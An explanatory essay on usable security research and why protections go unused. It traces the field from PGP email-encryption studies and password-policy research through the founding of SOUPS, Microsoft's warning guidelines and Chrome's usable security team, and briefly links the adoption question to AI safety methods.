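# Usable security research and the adoption of protections, from email encryption to AI safety tools

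## Why strong protections go unused

Usable security is the study of how people use, misuse or avoid security mechanisms, and the design of mechanisms that suit their users. It sits between computer security and human-computer interaction, the study of how people work with machines. The protections it covers include encryption, password checks, web browser warnings and the safety tests a company runs before releasing a product. Many protections work as designed but do little good because their intended users switch them off, work around them or never start using them.

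For *Ideals and Reality*, a Princeton doctoral thesis, Gaw (2009) interviewed nine employees of an activist organisation whose protests could end in arrest and whose staff could cite past infiltrations and raids. Those who needed to encrypt email used PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy"), an encryption program, with a free plug-in for their mail software. One employee, whom Gaw calls Jenny, had PGP on her computer. She had sent perhaps two encrypted messages before a round of nationwide protests more than two years earlier, and then stopped. By the time of the interview she had forgotten her password and thought she would need a refresher course. She did not remember the program as hard, and she understood that it kept outsiders from learning about a protest in advance, but she was puzzled about why "normal people" would encrypt ordinary messages.

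### Efficacy, usability and adoption

It helps to keep three questions about such a case apart: does the protection work, can people use it, and do they use it?

Efficacy is whether a protection stops the harm when someone operates it correctly. PGP does, because anyone who copies a PGP-encrypted message from the network or the mail server cannot read it. Usability is whether the intended users can operate the protection correctly without unreasonable effort, and Jenny said she could. Adoption is whether they use it regularly in their own work, without supervision. Jenny had a copy of PGP on her hard disk, so encryption was available to her, but she did not use it regularly.

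In other groups too, some people who can use a protection don't keep using it. Borradaile, Kretschmer and colleagues (2021), in *The Motivated Can Encrypt (Even with PGP)*, followed up people who had taken PGP workshops, most of them activists. The trainers took more than 100 people through a 20-step worksheet, and only one failed to send an encrypted email. The researchers surveyed 71 of them between 6 and 40 months after the training and could analyse 19 cases. Ten of the 19 still used PGP. Nine of the 11 who rated the software as fairly easy were still using it, compared with one of the eight who found it harder.

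So ease mattered a lot in this group, but two people found PGP easy and still stopped using it. Both had come to the workshop for their group's sake rather than their own, and both did activism that could get them fired, fined or criminally charged. The sample is tiny and includes only people who chose the training and then answered a survey about it, which probably biases the results in PGP's favor. The ease ratings were also collected at the follow-up, when the people still encrypting had months or years of practice.

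Ordinary users rarely encrypt their email. *27 Years and 81 Million Opportunities Later* (2022) analysed 27 years of email at a large university, about 81.6 million messages from 37,089 users. Only 5.46% of the users had ever used PGP or S/MIME, the other main standard for secure email, and 0.06% of the messages were encrypted. Even S/MIME users who had already exchanged the credentials needed to encrypt to each other encrypted only 3.36% of the mail between them on average. One reason is that encryption has to be set up in each mail program, and people who read their mail in several programs encrypted less.

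### Keys, certificates and other basic terms

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, in effect a long secret number, can unscramble it. In older systems, the sender and recipient had to share the same key beforehand. Public-key encryption removes that requirement. *Key pair*, a glossary entry from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, explains that each person creates two mathematically connected keys, a private key to keep secret and a public key that anyone may see. If Alice wants to write to Bob, she encrypts her message with Bob's public key, and only Bob's private key can decrypt it. Alice can also sign a message with her own private key, and anyone can check the signature with her public key.

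The difficulty is knowing whose key is whose. If an attacker gives Alice his own public key under Bob's name, she can use the encryption software correctly and still encrypt her message to the attacker. PGP users have to check keys themselves or rely on people they trust to vouch for the keys. The alternative is a certificate, a signed statement by a trusted authority that a public key belongs to a named website or person.

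HTTPS is the encrypted and authenticated form of the protocol that carries web pages. When a browser opens an HTTPS page, it checks the site's certificate before exchanging anything private with the site. If the check fails, the browser shows a warning, and someone who only wanted to read a page has to decide what to do.

HTTPS protects data on its way to the website, whose operator can then read it. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender's and the recipient's devices can decrypt the data, so the service in between receives only scrambled text. PGP works this way, and so do messaging apps such as Signal and WhatsApp. EFF's *A Deep Dive on End-to-End Encryption* describes the technique as once complicated to set up. In a messaging app, the phone does the work that Jenny had to do herself with PGP. According to EFF's *Public key encryption*, it automatically hides the private key and sends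 out the public one when the user signs up.

None of this stops phishing, in which an impostor tricks people into giving up credentials or access. A fraudulent site can hold a valid certificate for its own address, and the browser will then encrypt the victim's password and send it to the thief.

A default is what a system does when the user chooses nothing. Email programs send messages unencrypted by default, so Jenny's mail stayed readable though she never chose that. Telemetry is usage data that software sends to its maker. A browser company can use it to count how many people click past a warning on an ordinary day, which a laboratory study cannot do.

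### A principle without much research, 1975 to 1996

Computer scientists stated the principle of usable protection long before they had much evidence about it. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), a tutorial on how shared computers keep one person's data from another, lists eight design principles. Under the last, "psychological acceptability", the interface should be easy enough that users "routinely and automatically apply the protection mechanisms correctly". The mechanism should also match the user's picture of what needs protecting, because users who have to translate that picture into a very different specification language will make mistakes.

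Under fail-safe defaults, another of the eight principles, a system refuses access unless someone has explicitly granted it, because users soon notice a mistaken refusal, while a mistaken permission can go unnoticed. Saltzer and Schroeder drew the principles from experience and thought them most useful as warnings. They gave no measure or test for psychological acceptability.

Twenty-one years later, Zurko and Simon found in *User-Centered Security* (1996) that fail-safe defaults had become a standard idea in the security literature, but that very little work had followed on user-friendly security. They found only two published studies since 1985 that applied ordinary usability methods to a secure system. Mosteller and Ballas logged users' errors and found that the pattern did not change as people gained experience. Karat's team tested mock-ups of a security application on users, revised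 the design, retested it, and met the usability goal it had set. Zurko and Simon took this to mean that security software is no harder to improve than other software. Two studies are weak evidence for that, though Karat's directly demonstrated that usability testing can improve a security application.

Zurko and Simon pointed to the field's military roots to explain why security designers had neglected usability. Armed forces select and train people to follow even onerous procedures, so designers were under less pressure to make systems easy to use. Zurko and Simon proposed the term "user-centered security" for models, mechanisms and software with usability as a primary goal. They saw the most promise in starting a design from the user's needs instead of testing a finished product.

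One of their examples is the default access setting for new files. Unix let people set this default once per session, and someone who moved from public files to private ones during the day was unlikely to remember to tighten it. Two other operating systems, Multics and VMS, attached the default to the directory, so the right setting applied wherever the user was working.

Zurko and Simon saw usability problems even in well-intended security designs. The principle of least privilege, another of the eight from 1975, says that users should hold only the powers that their current task requires. But people work on parts of several tasks at once, and they find it irritating to switch on powers they know they have. Zurko and Simon also reported that in their own prototype, which used rules to control access to files, it was hard to tell which rules governed a given file. They liked the way PGP let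 each user decide whom to trust, but doubted that casual users could manage their keys safely. That doubt was untested until Whitten and Tygar had novices use PGP in a 1999 laboratory study.

In *Security and the User*, the outline of a conference panel from the late 1990s, Treese called it an axiom that users are the weakest link, but noted that most security work dealt with technology. The people then starting to shop and bank online were not employees, so nobody could enforce a security policy on them.

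### Passwords at work

Even enforceable policies did not always produce security. The theoretical case for strict password rules is simple arithmetic. A machine that tries a million passwords a second can get through all 456,976 possible four-letter passwords in under half a second. Longer passwords, random characters and frequent changes all make the attacker's job harder, if people respond to the rules as the designers expect. When they did not, security departments tended to conclude that users were careless.

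Adams and Sasse (1999) disputed that conclusion in *Users Are Not the Enemy*. The cost of resetting forgotten passwords at a technology company prompted their study. *Designing for the Human Element in Security*, a set of slides on the history of the field, identifies the company as BT, the British telecoms firm. Adams and Sasse collected 139 questionnaires, about half from that company and the rest from organisations around the world. They then interviewed 30 people at the technology company and a construction firm.

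Half of the respondents to Adams and Sasse's questionnaire said they wrote their passwords down, and the other half left the question blank. Interviewees blamed the password rules. One said he had to write his password down because he was forced to change it every month. Others numbered their passwords (name1, name2, name3), which satisfied the rule, but similar items interfere with one another in memory, so they wrote these down too. Adams and Sasse concluded that forced changes lower an organisation's overall security.

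Some rules clashed with the way people worked. The technology company issued individual passwords for work that teams did together, and staff wanted shared ones. The construction firm issued group passwords even for personal material such as email, and staff there rejected the policy just as firmly. Individual passwords were supposed to make people accountable, since the system could log who had done what, but most users had never thought of this. The one interviewee who had worked it out used colleagues' passwords for certain transactions, so that those colleagues would take the blame if anything went wrong.

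Users' ignorance made things worse, and Adams and Sasse held the security departments largely responsible for it. The departments followed a military need-to-know doctrine and told users as little as possible. Without guidance, one employee reasoned that a stranger would be unlikely to guess a wife's maiden name. Many users mistook their user ID for a second password that they had to memorise and guard. This led to what Adams and Sasse call a "vicious circle", in which users get round a burdensome mechanism, and the department takes this as proof that users are insecure and brings in a stricter one that takes even more effort.

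Staff at the construction firm, where security was poor and the threats were obvious, took exemplary care of their own passwords, which is especially good evidence against the charge of carelessness.

Adams and Sasse proposed telling people more about threats and about what makes a password strong, and also asking less of them. The technology company did some of both. It installed a program that tried to crack employees' passwords, advised those whose passwords were cracked, and decided to introduce single sign-on (one login for many systems) for the people with the most passwords. Adams and Sasse did not measure whether either step helped. They also did not compare how many passwords an attacker could break with and without forced changes, so their claim about forced changes rests on what people said they did. The interviews are much stronger evidence for the more modest claim that behaviour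 that looked negligent to the security department usually had a reason.

### Follow-on work and its rivals

In this history, follow-on work is research that takes a protection already known to work and changes its form until people use it. The researcher leaves the cryptography or the password check alone and changes what surrounds it, such as the wording, the number of steps, or how much the software does automatically. Single sign-on, for example, keeps the password check but gives employees one password to remember instead of a dozen. This work succeeds if more people adopt the protection. An experiment in which more people complete a task does not show that they will adopt it, and Gaw warns that it is unclear whether gains in usability lead to gains in adoption.

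The same question now arises for AI safety methods, which test, explain, monitor or limit AI systems so that they do less harm. Researchers keep producing these methods, but the laboratories that build the systems largely decide which ones to use. A method that performs well in a paper may be too awkward for an engineer to run every week.

Usability research is only one possible reason people take up a protection. The maker may have turned it on by default, or someone may have automated the laborious part, as messaging apps do with keys. A company that controls a browser, phone system or app store can use that platform power to make things difficult for websites and developers that lack the protection. A break-in at the firm or news of government surveillance can also prompt adoption, and statutes or insurance terms can require a protection however awkward it is. These causes are hard to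 separate because they influence one another. For example, a company may change a default because of a usability study, or commission the study after it has already decided to make the change.

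## Studies of email encryption, 1999 to 2006

In 1996, when Zurko and Simon doubted that casual users could manage PGP keys safely, PGP was a separate program that did not work smoothly with people's email. Garfinkel writes in his MIT doctoral thesis, *Design Principles and Patterns for Computer Systems* (2005), that the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP in 1991 and that it caught on only in some technical and academic communities. PGP 5.0, a commercial version from 1997, came with buttons, icons and plug-ins for popular mail programs. Its marketing promised to make cryptography "accessible for novice computer users".

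In *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt*, Whitten and Tygar (1999) tested whether beginners could use PGP 5.0 to encrypt email. They picked PGP 5.0 because its interface was good by the standards of consumer software. They reasoned that if beginners still failed with it, ordinary interface design was not enough for security.

### Sending one message with PGP 5.0

A newcomer who wanted to exchange protected email had to do the following:

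1. Make a key pair, and choose a pass phrase to guard the private key.
2. Publish the public key, either by emailing it to each correspondent or by posting it on a key server, a public database that lists keys under people's names.
3. Fetch each recipient's public key from the key server, or ask the recipient for it.
4. Decide whether each key really belongs to the person named on it. PGP displayed two ratings to help with this. "Validity" meant how sure the user was of the key's owner, and "trust" meant how far the user relied on that owner to vouch for other people's keys.
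5. Encrypt the message with the recipients' public keys, and sign it with the sender's own private key.
6. Decrypt the reply with the private key, and check the signature on it with the other person's public key.

Nobody gave Whitten and Tygar's participants such a list. They had to work out the steps from the program's menus and a 132-page manual.

Whitten and Tygar judged PGP by their own definition, under which security software is usable if its intended users reliably learn which security tasks they need to do, can work out how to do them, don't make dangerous errors, and are comfortable enough with the interface to keep using it. The last condition is close to adoption because it concerns continued use.

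They also named five properties that make security harder to design for than word processing, for example. One is that users are unmotivated. People sit down to send email, so they put off learning about keys and hope that things are safe. Another is that security often depends on abstract rules, which are unfamiliar to most people who aren't programmers. PGP had a built-in rule that rated a key as valid once enough trusted keys had signed it, and a user could easily change the ratings without knowing that the rule existed.

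Lack of feedback is a problem because only the user knows what the right outcome is. A mail program can't warn that a secret is going out unencrypted if it can't identify which messages are secret. The "barn door" property, named after the proverb about shutting the barn door after the horse has bolted, is that nobody can undo an exposure, because an attacker may have copied a secret that was unprotected for even a moment. Finally, security is only as strong as its weakest link. PGP's encryption was strong, but people in the study tended to protect their private keys with pass phrases of eight to ten characters, much like ordinary passwords.

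### The 1999 test

Whitten and Tygar first did a cognitive walkthrough, in which evaluators step through a program as if they were beginners and note likely mistakes. They found many small problems. Anyone who deletes a private key without a backup can never again read the messages encrypted to it, but PGP displayed the same question as for any other key: "Do you really want to delete these items?" PGP also recommended backing up keys somewhere other than the main hard drive, but offered its own folder as the default location.

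The laboratory test had 12 participants, all experienced email users, none of whom could explain the difference between public and private key cryptography. All had at least some college education, and they included programmers, graphic artists and a medical student. Each played the coordinator of a political campaign and had 90 minutes to sign, encrypt and send a secret itinerary to five colleagues. An experimenter at another computer played the colleagues, answering questions by email and complaining when they could not decrypt something.

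Four of the 12 participants sent correctly encrypted email to the team. Three sent the itinerary unencrypted while exploring the program. Two of those three noticed at once, but the other seemed to think the encryption happened by itself, and he never found out how to encrypt. Another participant needed more than 30 minutes to find out how. One of the four who succeeded then tried for 25 minutes to read a colleague's encrypted reply, without success.

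The day after Whitten presented these results, Wheeler (1999), in *PGP User Interface work at CMU*, urged developers of free PGP-compatible software to learn from them. Werner Koch forwarded the message to the developers of GnuPG, one such program.

Twelve participants are enough to show that a program has serious problems, but far too few to measure how common those problems are. Four successes in 12 are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 10% to 65%. The participants also got different amounts of help, and two of the four succeeded only after fairly explicit hints from their "colleagues". Whitten and Tygar reply that hints could hide a problem but not create one. That's a fair defense of a study meant to find problems, but the hints still make the success count somewhat unreliable. Garfinkel, who scored the sessions from a longer technical report on the same test, credits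 three people with success instead of four, and one of his three is not among the original four.

Whitten and Tygar concluded more broadly that security needs its own principles of interface design. Their evidence for this is weaker, because PGP 5.0 had faults that ordinary usability testing might have caught, and they did not fix those faults and test again. Karat's team had done so successfully with another security application.

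The role-play instructions told participants to encrypt, so the test could not show whether they would have thought of it themselves, which is the first condition in the definition. But the test also made learning hard, because participants had 90 minutes alone with a manual. Nearly everyone in the later workshops that Borradaile and colleagues followed up managed it with a trainer's help.

### Encrypting with the wrong key

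Eleven participants figured out how to encrypt, but seven of them encrypted the itinerary using only their own public keys. Their colleagues could not read it, since only the sender's private key would decrypt it. An eighth participant made a new key pair for each colleague and encrypted the itinerary with those keys, but the colleagues could not read it either because they did not have the private keys.

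These people had found the right button but misunderstood what the keys are for. The mistake was reasonable, because an ordinary key both locks and unlocks a door, and people lock things with their own keys. With PGP, the sender needs the recipient's key, which the recipient must already have made and shared. Even if Alice is willing and competent, she can't encrypt a message to Bob until he has done this. Garfinkel calls this the "Public Key Deadlock".

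Obtaining keys was also a problem for people who argued about encryption on mailing lists. In a thread about a radio story, one man had asked for an encrypted email, by any secure method the sender liked. In *E-Mail Encryption Rare in Everyday Use*, Laurie (2006) pointed out that the man would need to publish a key first.

Participants in the 1999 test also had to decide whether the keys on the server were genuine. Of the eight who fetched the team's keys, only three worried about this. One of them noticed that the campaign manager had signed all the keys and accepted them on that basis. Another was so distressed at not knowing whether to trust the keys that she got no further. Garfinkel argues that she may have been the only participant to respond correctly. Nobody had given her a way to check the keys, such as reading them out over the phone, so a rival campaign could have posted fake ones.

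Better icons would have eased some of the confusion but not removed the deadlock. Designers could either teach people how the keys work or make software that handles the keys for them.

### Teaching people or automating the keys

Whitten and Tygar expected only limited help from training or automation. Employers can require their staff to take training, but nobody can require it of home users. They wrote that automation might work for securing a communications channel, but not for setting access rules when someone wants to share only some files. Email is a communications channel, so by their reasoning it was one of the better candidates for automation.

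For her 2004 dissertation, Whitten tried teaching users about encryption with Lime, a mock-up whose six help screens explained key pairs, signatures and the need to exchange public keys. According to Garfinkel, she reported that 45% of participants succeeded at certifying keys with the staged lessons, compared with 0% and 10% without them. Garfinkel thought the study was too flawed for a numerical comparison with his own.

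Other researchers preferred automation. Roth, Straub and Richter (2005), in *Security and usability engineering with particular attention to electronic mail*, designed a scheme that exchanged keys without involving the user and left verifying each key's owner as a separate step. Garfinkel's key continuity management replaced the trusted authority that normally vouches for a certificate with a record of past contact.

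In key continuity management, the mail program automatically makes a key pair when someone sets up an email address. It attaches the public key to every outgoing message in a certificate that it signs itself. The recipient's program stores that key with the sender's address and marks the first message as coming from a new identity. If the next message carries the same key, the program indicates that nothing has changed. If it carries a different key or no signature, the program shows a warning. SSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, already handled keys this way, and Peter Gutmann, a security researcher, named the method.

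The first contact is the weak point because nobody vouches for the first key. If an attacker writes before the real person does, the recipient's software stores the attacker's key as genuine and later warns about the real person's key. Garfinkel accepted this risk because so few people obtained certificates, and he argued that key continuity was better than no check.

### Johnny 2

Garfinkel and his supervisor Robert Miller tested the method on 43 people in *Johnny 2*. They reused the campaign scenario and added an attacker from the rival campaign who wanted the candidate's secret schedule. A simulated add-on called CoPilot put a coloured border around each message. Yellow meant a new identity, green a familiar key, red a changed key, and grey a missing signature.

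The attacker sent up to three emails. In the new-key attack, "Paul" wrote from Paul's usual address but with a different key. In the new-identity attack, "Sarah" wrote from an unfamiliar Hotmail address with its own key and said she was working at home. In the unsigned-message attack, an email in the name of Maria, the participant's boss, ordered the participant to send the schedule to both "Paul" and "Sarah" at once.

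Garfinkel had planned one group with the coloured borders and one without. In the first dozen sessions, the attacker fooled people in both groups, and many of those with the borders ignored them. He then added a third group, who had the borders and also heard a 50-second explanation of the colours. The table shows how many people in each group tried to send the schedule when the attacker asked for it.

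| Attack | No colours | Colours | Colours and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| New key | 10 of 14 | 9 of 14 | 2 of 15 |
| New identity | 11 of 14 | 7 of 14 | 9 of 15 |
| Unsigned message | 9 of 11 | 7 of 12 | 6 of 14 |

(The thesis prints 75% next to "9 of 11", so one of those two figures is a slip.)

Colours alone made almost no difference against the new-key attack, while colours with an explanation stopped it in 13 of 15 cases. The explanation included a warning that a red border might mean an impostor, so it may have put people on their guard as well as teaching them to read the borders. The study had no group that heard about impostors but saw no colours, so it could not separate the two effects.

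The differences between the groups' responses to the new-identity attack could easily be due to chance. The explanation did not link the yellow border to impostors, but Garfinkel doubts that this omission was the reason, since many participants debated aloud whether the new Sarah was genuine and then decided to trust her. Key continuity can't show whether she was, because a friend's first message from a new account gets the same yellow border as an attacker's.

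The protection against unsigned messages was only partial. One participant, a doctoral student in education, noticed that Maria's message was unsigned and remarked that she usually signed, but sent the schedule anyway, saying "she is my boss". The student might have been more careful with a real employer's secret. Another participant said that in real life they would definitely have telephoned to check a Hotmail address.

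Garfinkel reports that all but one of the 43 participants could send and receive secure messages, a much better result than in 1999. But the experimenters had made the certificates and installed some of them beforehand, so participants did not have to do the tasks that most people had failed in the earlier test. Only about a third clicked the "Encrypt" button when they sent the schedule. Some of them believed that encryption would keep it from anyone outside the campaign. But the mail program had automatically stored the fake Sarah's key along with everyone else's, so it would encrypt the schedule to her without warning.

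### Automation without feedback

PGP's makers were also automating encryption. PGP 9 had a wizard for making keys, decrypted incoming mail automatically, and used a background program to encrypt outgoing mail when it could. *Why Johnny Still Can't Encrypt*, by Sheng, Broderick and colleagues, reported a 2006 pilot study of PGP 9 with six novices who read their email in Outlook Express.

The six novices had little trouble making keys, and all of them could decrypt messages because PGP did it automatically. But none of them managed to encrypt a message, sign one or verify a key. While they were writing an email, nothing on the screen showed whether PGP would encrypt it. A notice appeared only after an encrypted message had been sent. The participants kept using the S/MIME toolbar in Outlook Express, apparently unaware that PGP was running in the background. To sign a message, they would have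 had to right-click a small icon in a corner of the Windows desktop.

Automatic decryption also gave attackers a way to deceive users. Sheng and colleagues sent emails containing text made to look like a message that PGP had just decrypted, and two of five participants could not identify the legitimate emails.

Six people is a very small sample, and no successes in six is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 46%. The explanation is more persuasive than the count because it rests on a defect that anyone could see by opening the program. People using PGP 5.0 had failed to carry out the steps, whereas those using PGP 9 could not tell whether the software had carried them out.

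Whitten had warned about this in her dissertation, arguing against automating security invisibly if the system would sometimes make mistakes. Sheng and colleagues recommended showing people, before they press "send", whether PGP will encrypt the message. Messaging apps later avoided the problem by encrypting every message, so users had no unencrypted messages to overlook.

The PGP 9 result only partly supports the 1999 forecast about automation. It is evidence against automation that works some of the time and doesn't show users when it is working. Garfinkel had tried fuller automation in Stream, his own program, which created and distributed keys and encrypted whenever it had the recipient's key. He predicted that all 12 of the 1999 participants would have completed their tasks with Stream, but he never ran that test. Stream left users open to impostors, which is why he added CoPilot's warnings.

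### Demand for encrypted email

In all of these experiments, researchers first told people to protect something. Outside the laboratory, many people had email programs that could encrypt but did not know it. In August 2004, Garfinkel and colleagues surveyed merchants who sold goods through Amazon. About 81% read their email in a program that supported S/MIME, but 59% did not know whether their program could encrypt, and another 9% did not know what encryption was. The merchants had volunteered for a survey on email security, so the general public probably knew less.

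Those S/MIME programs had already fixed several of PGP 5.0's faults. They used one type of key instead of PGP's two incompatible types, labeled their buttons "Encrypt" and "Sign", and decrypted messages automatically. Users still had to obtain a certificate first, and few did, even though one company gave them away and the process took less than an hour. Roth and colleagues attributed the low use of email security to the effort involved, which apparently outweighed the benefits people saw.

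Making encryption easier reduces the effort, but it doesn't increase the benefits or address what other people think of those who use it. *Secrecy, flagging, and paranoia* (Gaw, Felten and Fernandez-Kelly, 2006), the first report on the activist organisation where Jenny worked, found that staff saw routine encryption of everything as paranoid. They took an encrypted email to be urgent as well as confidential, so they were annoyed when they decrypted one and found something mundane. Encryption had that meaning only because most email was sent unencrypted. A better PGP plug-in would not have changed this, but encrypting everyone's mail by default might have.

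## How usable security became a research field and an industry job, 2003 to 2026

Garfinkel and Miller presented *Johnny 2* in July 2005 at a new conference, the Symposium on Usable Privacy and Security (SOUPS). Until then, researchers had published their studies of passwords and encryption at various conferences and in journals for specialists in either security or human-computer interaction. Lorrie Cranor, who chaired the first SOUPS, had moved from industry to Carnegie Mellon University. She told O'Gara (2019) that she had realised in the early 2000s how little anyone knew about making privacy and security tools usable.

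### The first conference

Carnegie Mellon CyLab's *SOUPS 2005* (2005) identifies a workshop at CHI 2003, the main conference on human-computer interaction, as the field's first formal gathering. Participants in a larger workshop at Rutgers University in July 2004 asked for an event that combined refereed papers with informal discussion, which led to SOUPS. It accepted 10 of 39 submissions, according to the foreword to its proceedings, reproduced by Springer Professional. Mary Ellen Zurko, who had proposed the term "user-centered security" with Simon in 1996, chaired the refereed papers. Garfinkel taught a tutorial on security for people with a usability background, and Jason Hong taught one on interface design for people with a security background.

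That year Cranor and Garfinkel also edited *Security and Usability*, a collection of 34 essays that reprinted *Users Are Not the Enemy* and *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt*. Cranor's laboratory at Carnegie Mellon, the CyLab Usable Privacy and Security Laboratory (CUPS), helped organise the conference and trained students for the field, including Steve Sheng, who ran the pilot study of PGP 9 the following year. CUPS describes three ways of making secure systems usable: build systems that "just work" without involving people, make systems intuitive, and teach people to do the security-critical tasks. Researchers on email encryption had been arguing over the same options.

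In *Report on Symposium on Usable Privacy and Security (SOUPS)*, Arshad and Reeder (2005) noted some weaknesses in the new field. Eight of the ten paper talks presented a new interface, but only four of those eight clearly described an evaluation. The evaluations measured different things, such as how well people remembered passwords or how satisfied they were, so the systems were hard to compare. Few security researchers spoke. Almost all the work concerned ordinary users, and Arshad asked who was looking out for the administrators of large networks.

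Over lunch, Reeder asked a few people how they would judge SOUPS. They mentioned citations, collaborations, attendance and the quality of submissions, but apparently not the number of people who used the protections.

### Growth and the move to USENIX

SOUPS received 65 submissions in 2010, 93 in 2015 and 132 in 2018, according to MyHuiban, a website that collects conference statistics. In 2025 it accepted 30 of 157 papers, according to USENIX's *Message from the SOUPS 2025 Program Co-Chairs* (2025). Other conferences also published more of this work. In *Human Factors in Security Research* (2021), Kaur, van Eeten and colleagues examined 14 conferences and found 21 papers from 2008 that studied people's behaviour directly, and 88 from 2018. Those 88 were still only 6.1% of the papers they considered for 2018.

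SOUPS became an independent body in 2016, with hosting and administrative help from USENIX, an association that runs computing conferences. Since 2018 it has usually met alongside the USENIX Security Symposium, so its participants have more contact with the security researchers whom Arshad had missed in 2005. The 2026 meeting took place in Hanover, Germany, in August because the organisers wanted to make SOUPS easier to reach for Europeans and for others who have difficulty travelling to the United States. They plan to meet alongside USENIX Security in the United States again in 2027.

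EuroUSEC, Europe's specialist conference in the field, merged in 2026 with a workshop on the social side of security to form the University of Luxembourg's *Sociotechnical Privacy and Security conference* (2026).

### Microsoft's guidance for warnings

The keynote speaker at the first SOUPS, the firewall expert Bill Cheswick, talked about his father's Windows computer. Cheswick had found it full of adware and spyware, cleaned it, and found it infected again within weeks. His father was still getting his work done and insisted that security fixes not break anything. Cheswick proposed a stripped-down version of Windows, which only Microsoft could ship, with risky features turned off and very few services open to the network.

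Microsoft's security staff later tried to influence what the company's own engineers built. They summarised their advice on security warnings in the acronym NEAT, which The Register (2012) set out for its readers:

- **Necessary:** interrupt the user only if the software can't take a safe action by itself or put the decision off.
- **Explained:** describe the decision and give the user all the information needed to make it well.
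- **Actionable:** show a warning only if there are steps the user could realistically take to decide correctly, both when there is an attack and when there isn't.
- **Tested:** have many colleagues look at the warning, and run formal usability tests.

A second acronym, SPRUCE, lists what the explanation should contain: the source of the request, the process for deciding, the risk, the unique knowledge the user brings, the choices, and the evidence.

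The first criterion in NEAT, "Necessary", requires engineers to get rid of a warning if they can. "Actionable" is also a demanding test. A warning about a faulty website certificate fails it, however well it is worded, if the user has no way to tell an attacker from a careless site owner.

The guidance also had to be usable, because busy engineers had to remember it. A developer's blog post on sadev.co.za, *Security is hard for users, so let us clean up*, introduced the acronyms with a joke about taking a 24-page guideline with 68 bullet points on holiday. NEAT's effect is less clear. Engineers can learn an acronym without removing any warnings, so the number of warnings they removed or rewrote would be better evidence of adoption.

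### The Chrome team

At Google, Adrienne Porter Felt moved from research to product development. Her doctoral dissertation at Berkeley examined whether the permissions in Android and Chrome were useful. According to her USENIX speaker biography, she then joined Google's security research team, where she studied how people react to browser warnings, and later led Chrome's usable security team. That team builds the browser's security warnings, indicators and settings. The NDSS Symposium, which also invited her to speak, credits her with founding the team.

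The team was nicknamed Enamel, a name that appears on the title slide of Felt's talk *Improving Chrome's Security Warnings*. The people she credits include Robert Reeder, who co-edited the report on the first SOUPS, and Sunny Consolvo, who co-wrote the paper that won the best paper award at that conference. So usable security moved from the new conference into a product team partly because companies hired people who had attended it.

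A team like Enamel can change the product, whereas an outside academic can test a mock-up of a better warning but can't put it into everyone's browser. The team can also deal with problems behind the warning that new wording can't fix. Many certificate warnings in Chrome were false alarms, some caused by the login pages of hotel and airport networks. Felt's slides list work on detecting those pages and on remembering certificates the browser had seen before.

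The team can also experiment on people who are using the browser for their own purposes, for example by showing some Chrome users a copy of Firefox's warning. Academics have to recruit participants or get special permission. At the first SOUPS, Filippo Menczer of Indiana University described a study that sent people phishing emails without asking them first. The university's ethics board required changes to the design before allowing it, including an anonymous blog where participants could respond afterwards. The researchers checked whether the passwords people entered were valid but did not store them. A panellist or audience member at a later session pointed out that the federal rules behind such boards cover institutions that take federal money, not corporations. Product teams can therefore run experiments sooner, but with less outside scrutiny.

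Product teams also remain responsible for their changes after release. An academic project usually ends with a paper, while Felt worked on Chrome for a decade and could see whether a change lasted.

The standard advice was hard to follow even for a team that controlled the product. In the summary of a later talk, Felt described how the team had rebuilt Chrome's security interface to match best practice, and how hard that was in a browser with more than a billion users. A product team has to weigh security against other things that users and the company want. Outsiders can study the company's telemetry only if the company publishes it, and telemetry can't show why people ignore a warning.

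### Public bodies

Governments also paid for this research. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards and guidelines, has a Human-Centered Cybersecurity programme led by Julie Haney. Its researchers study topics including the adoption of security products, awareness training and the working practices of security staff. In Britain, government bodies and a research council set up the Research Institute in Science of Cyber Security (RISCS) at University College London in 2012. Its first director was Angela Sasse, who co-wrote *Users Are Not the Enemy*.

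Researchers can influence practice through standards without working for a software company. In *Towards Bridging the Research-Practice Gap*, Haney, Cunningham and Furman (2024) say that password research led to a revision of widely adopted digital identity guidelines. The revision reduced burdens such as frequent password changes, which employees had complained about to Adams and Sasse in the 1990s. Research on security labels for household devices also influenced the design of the US Cyber Trust Mark, a label for internet-connected products. Haney and colleagues say such cases "are not the norm".

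### Criticism of what the field publishes

Literature reviews have found that researchers study a narrow range of people. In *How WEIRD is Usable Privacy and Security Research?*, Hasegawa, Inoue and Akiyama (2023) examined 715 papers from 2017 to 2021 that reported studies with participants. They counted each country in each study as one sample. Western countries accounted for 79% of the samples, compared with 73% in a similar review of CHI papers, and the United States alone accounted for 42%. The non-Western share fell from 25% to 21% in usable security, while it rose at CHI over a similar period. About a third of the papers gave too little information to identify the participants' countries.

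Convenience explains much of this. In 81% of the studies where Hasegawa and colleagues could identify the participants' countries, researchers recruited only in the countries where they worked. The results may not apply in places where families share one phone, or to people who receive suspicious emails in a second language.

Researchers have also paid little attention to the people who build and run systems. Kaur and colleagues found 557 papers from 2008 to 2018 that studied people directly, but only 48 were about expert tasks such as programming or running a network. This gap, which Arshad had noticed in 2005, is serious because one administrator's mistake can expose thousands of users. It may be narrowing, since about 15% of the studies in Hasegawa and colleagues' later review recruited experts, but the two reviews covered different conferences and defined experts differently.

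Critics also complain that the field documents many failures and delivers few remedies. In Hasegawa and colleagues' review, about 40% of the studies evaluated a design, so most did not test a remedy. Neither review counted how many of the designs reached a product.

Researchers don't often follow up one another's suggestions either. In *How the Future Works at SOUPS*, Suray, Klemmer and colleagues (2024) found 129 suggestions for future work in the 27 papers from SOUPS 2019. One paper on older adults, for example, recommended measures to help them and suggested testing those measures "in the wild". Of the 978 later publications checked that cited the 2019 papers, only seven had carried out any of the suggestions, for a total of eight suggestions. Many suggestions were too vague to act on. The count may be somewhat low because one person did most of the checking, mainly from titles, abstracts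 and the passages around each citation, and because a company can act on a suggestion without publishing anything.

A reasonable reply to the complaint about remedies is that a study of failure can be useful without a new design. In the password research, for example, the remedy was to drop a rule. The reviews also leave out some of the work closest to deployment. Hasegawa and colleagues excluded papers that analysed how a service's actual users responded to browser warnings, because nobody had recruited those users. That exclusion made sense for a review of recruitment, but it makes the 40% figure a poor guide to what product teams were doing.

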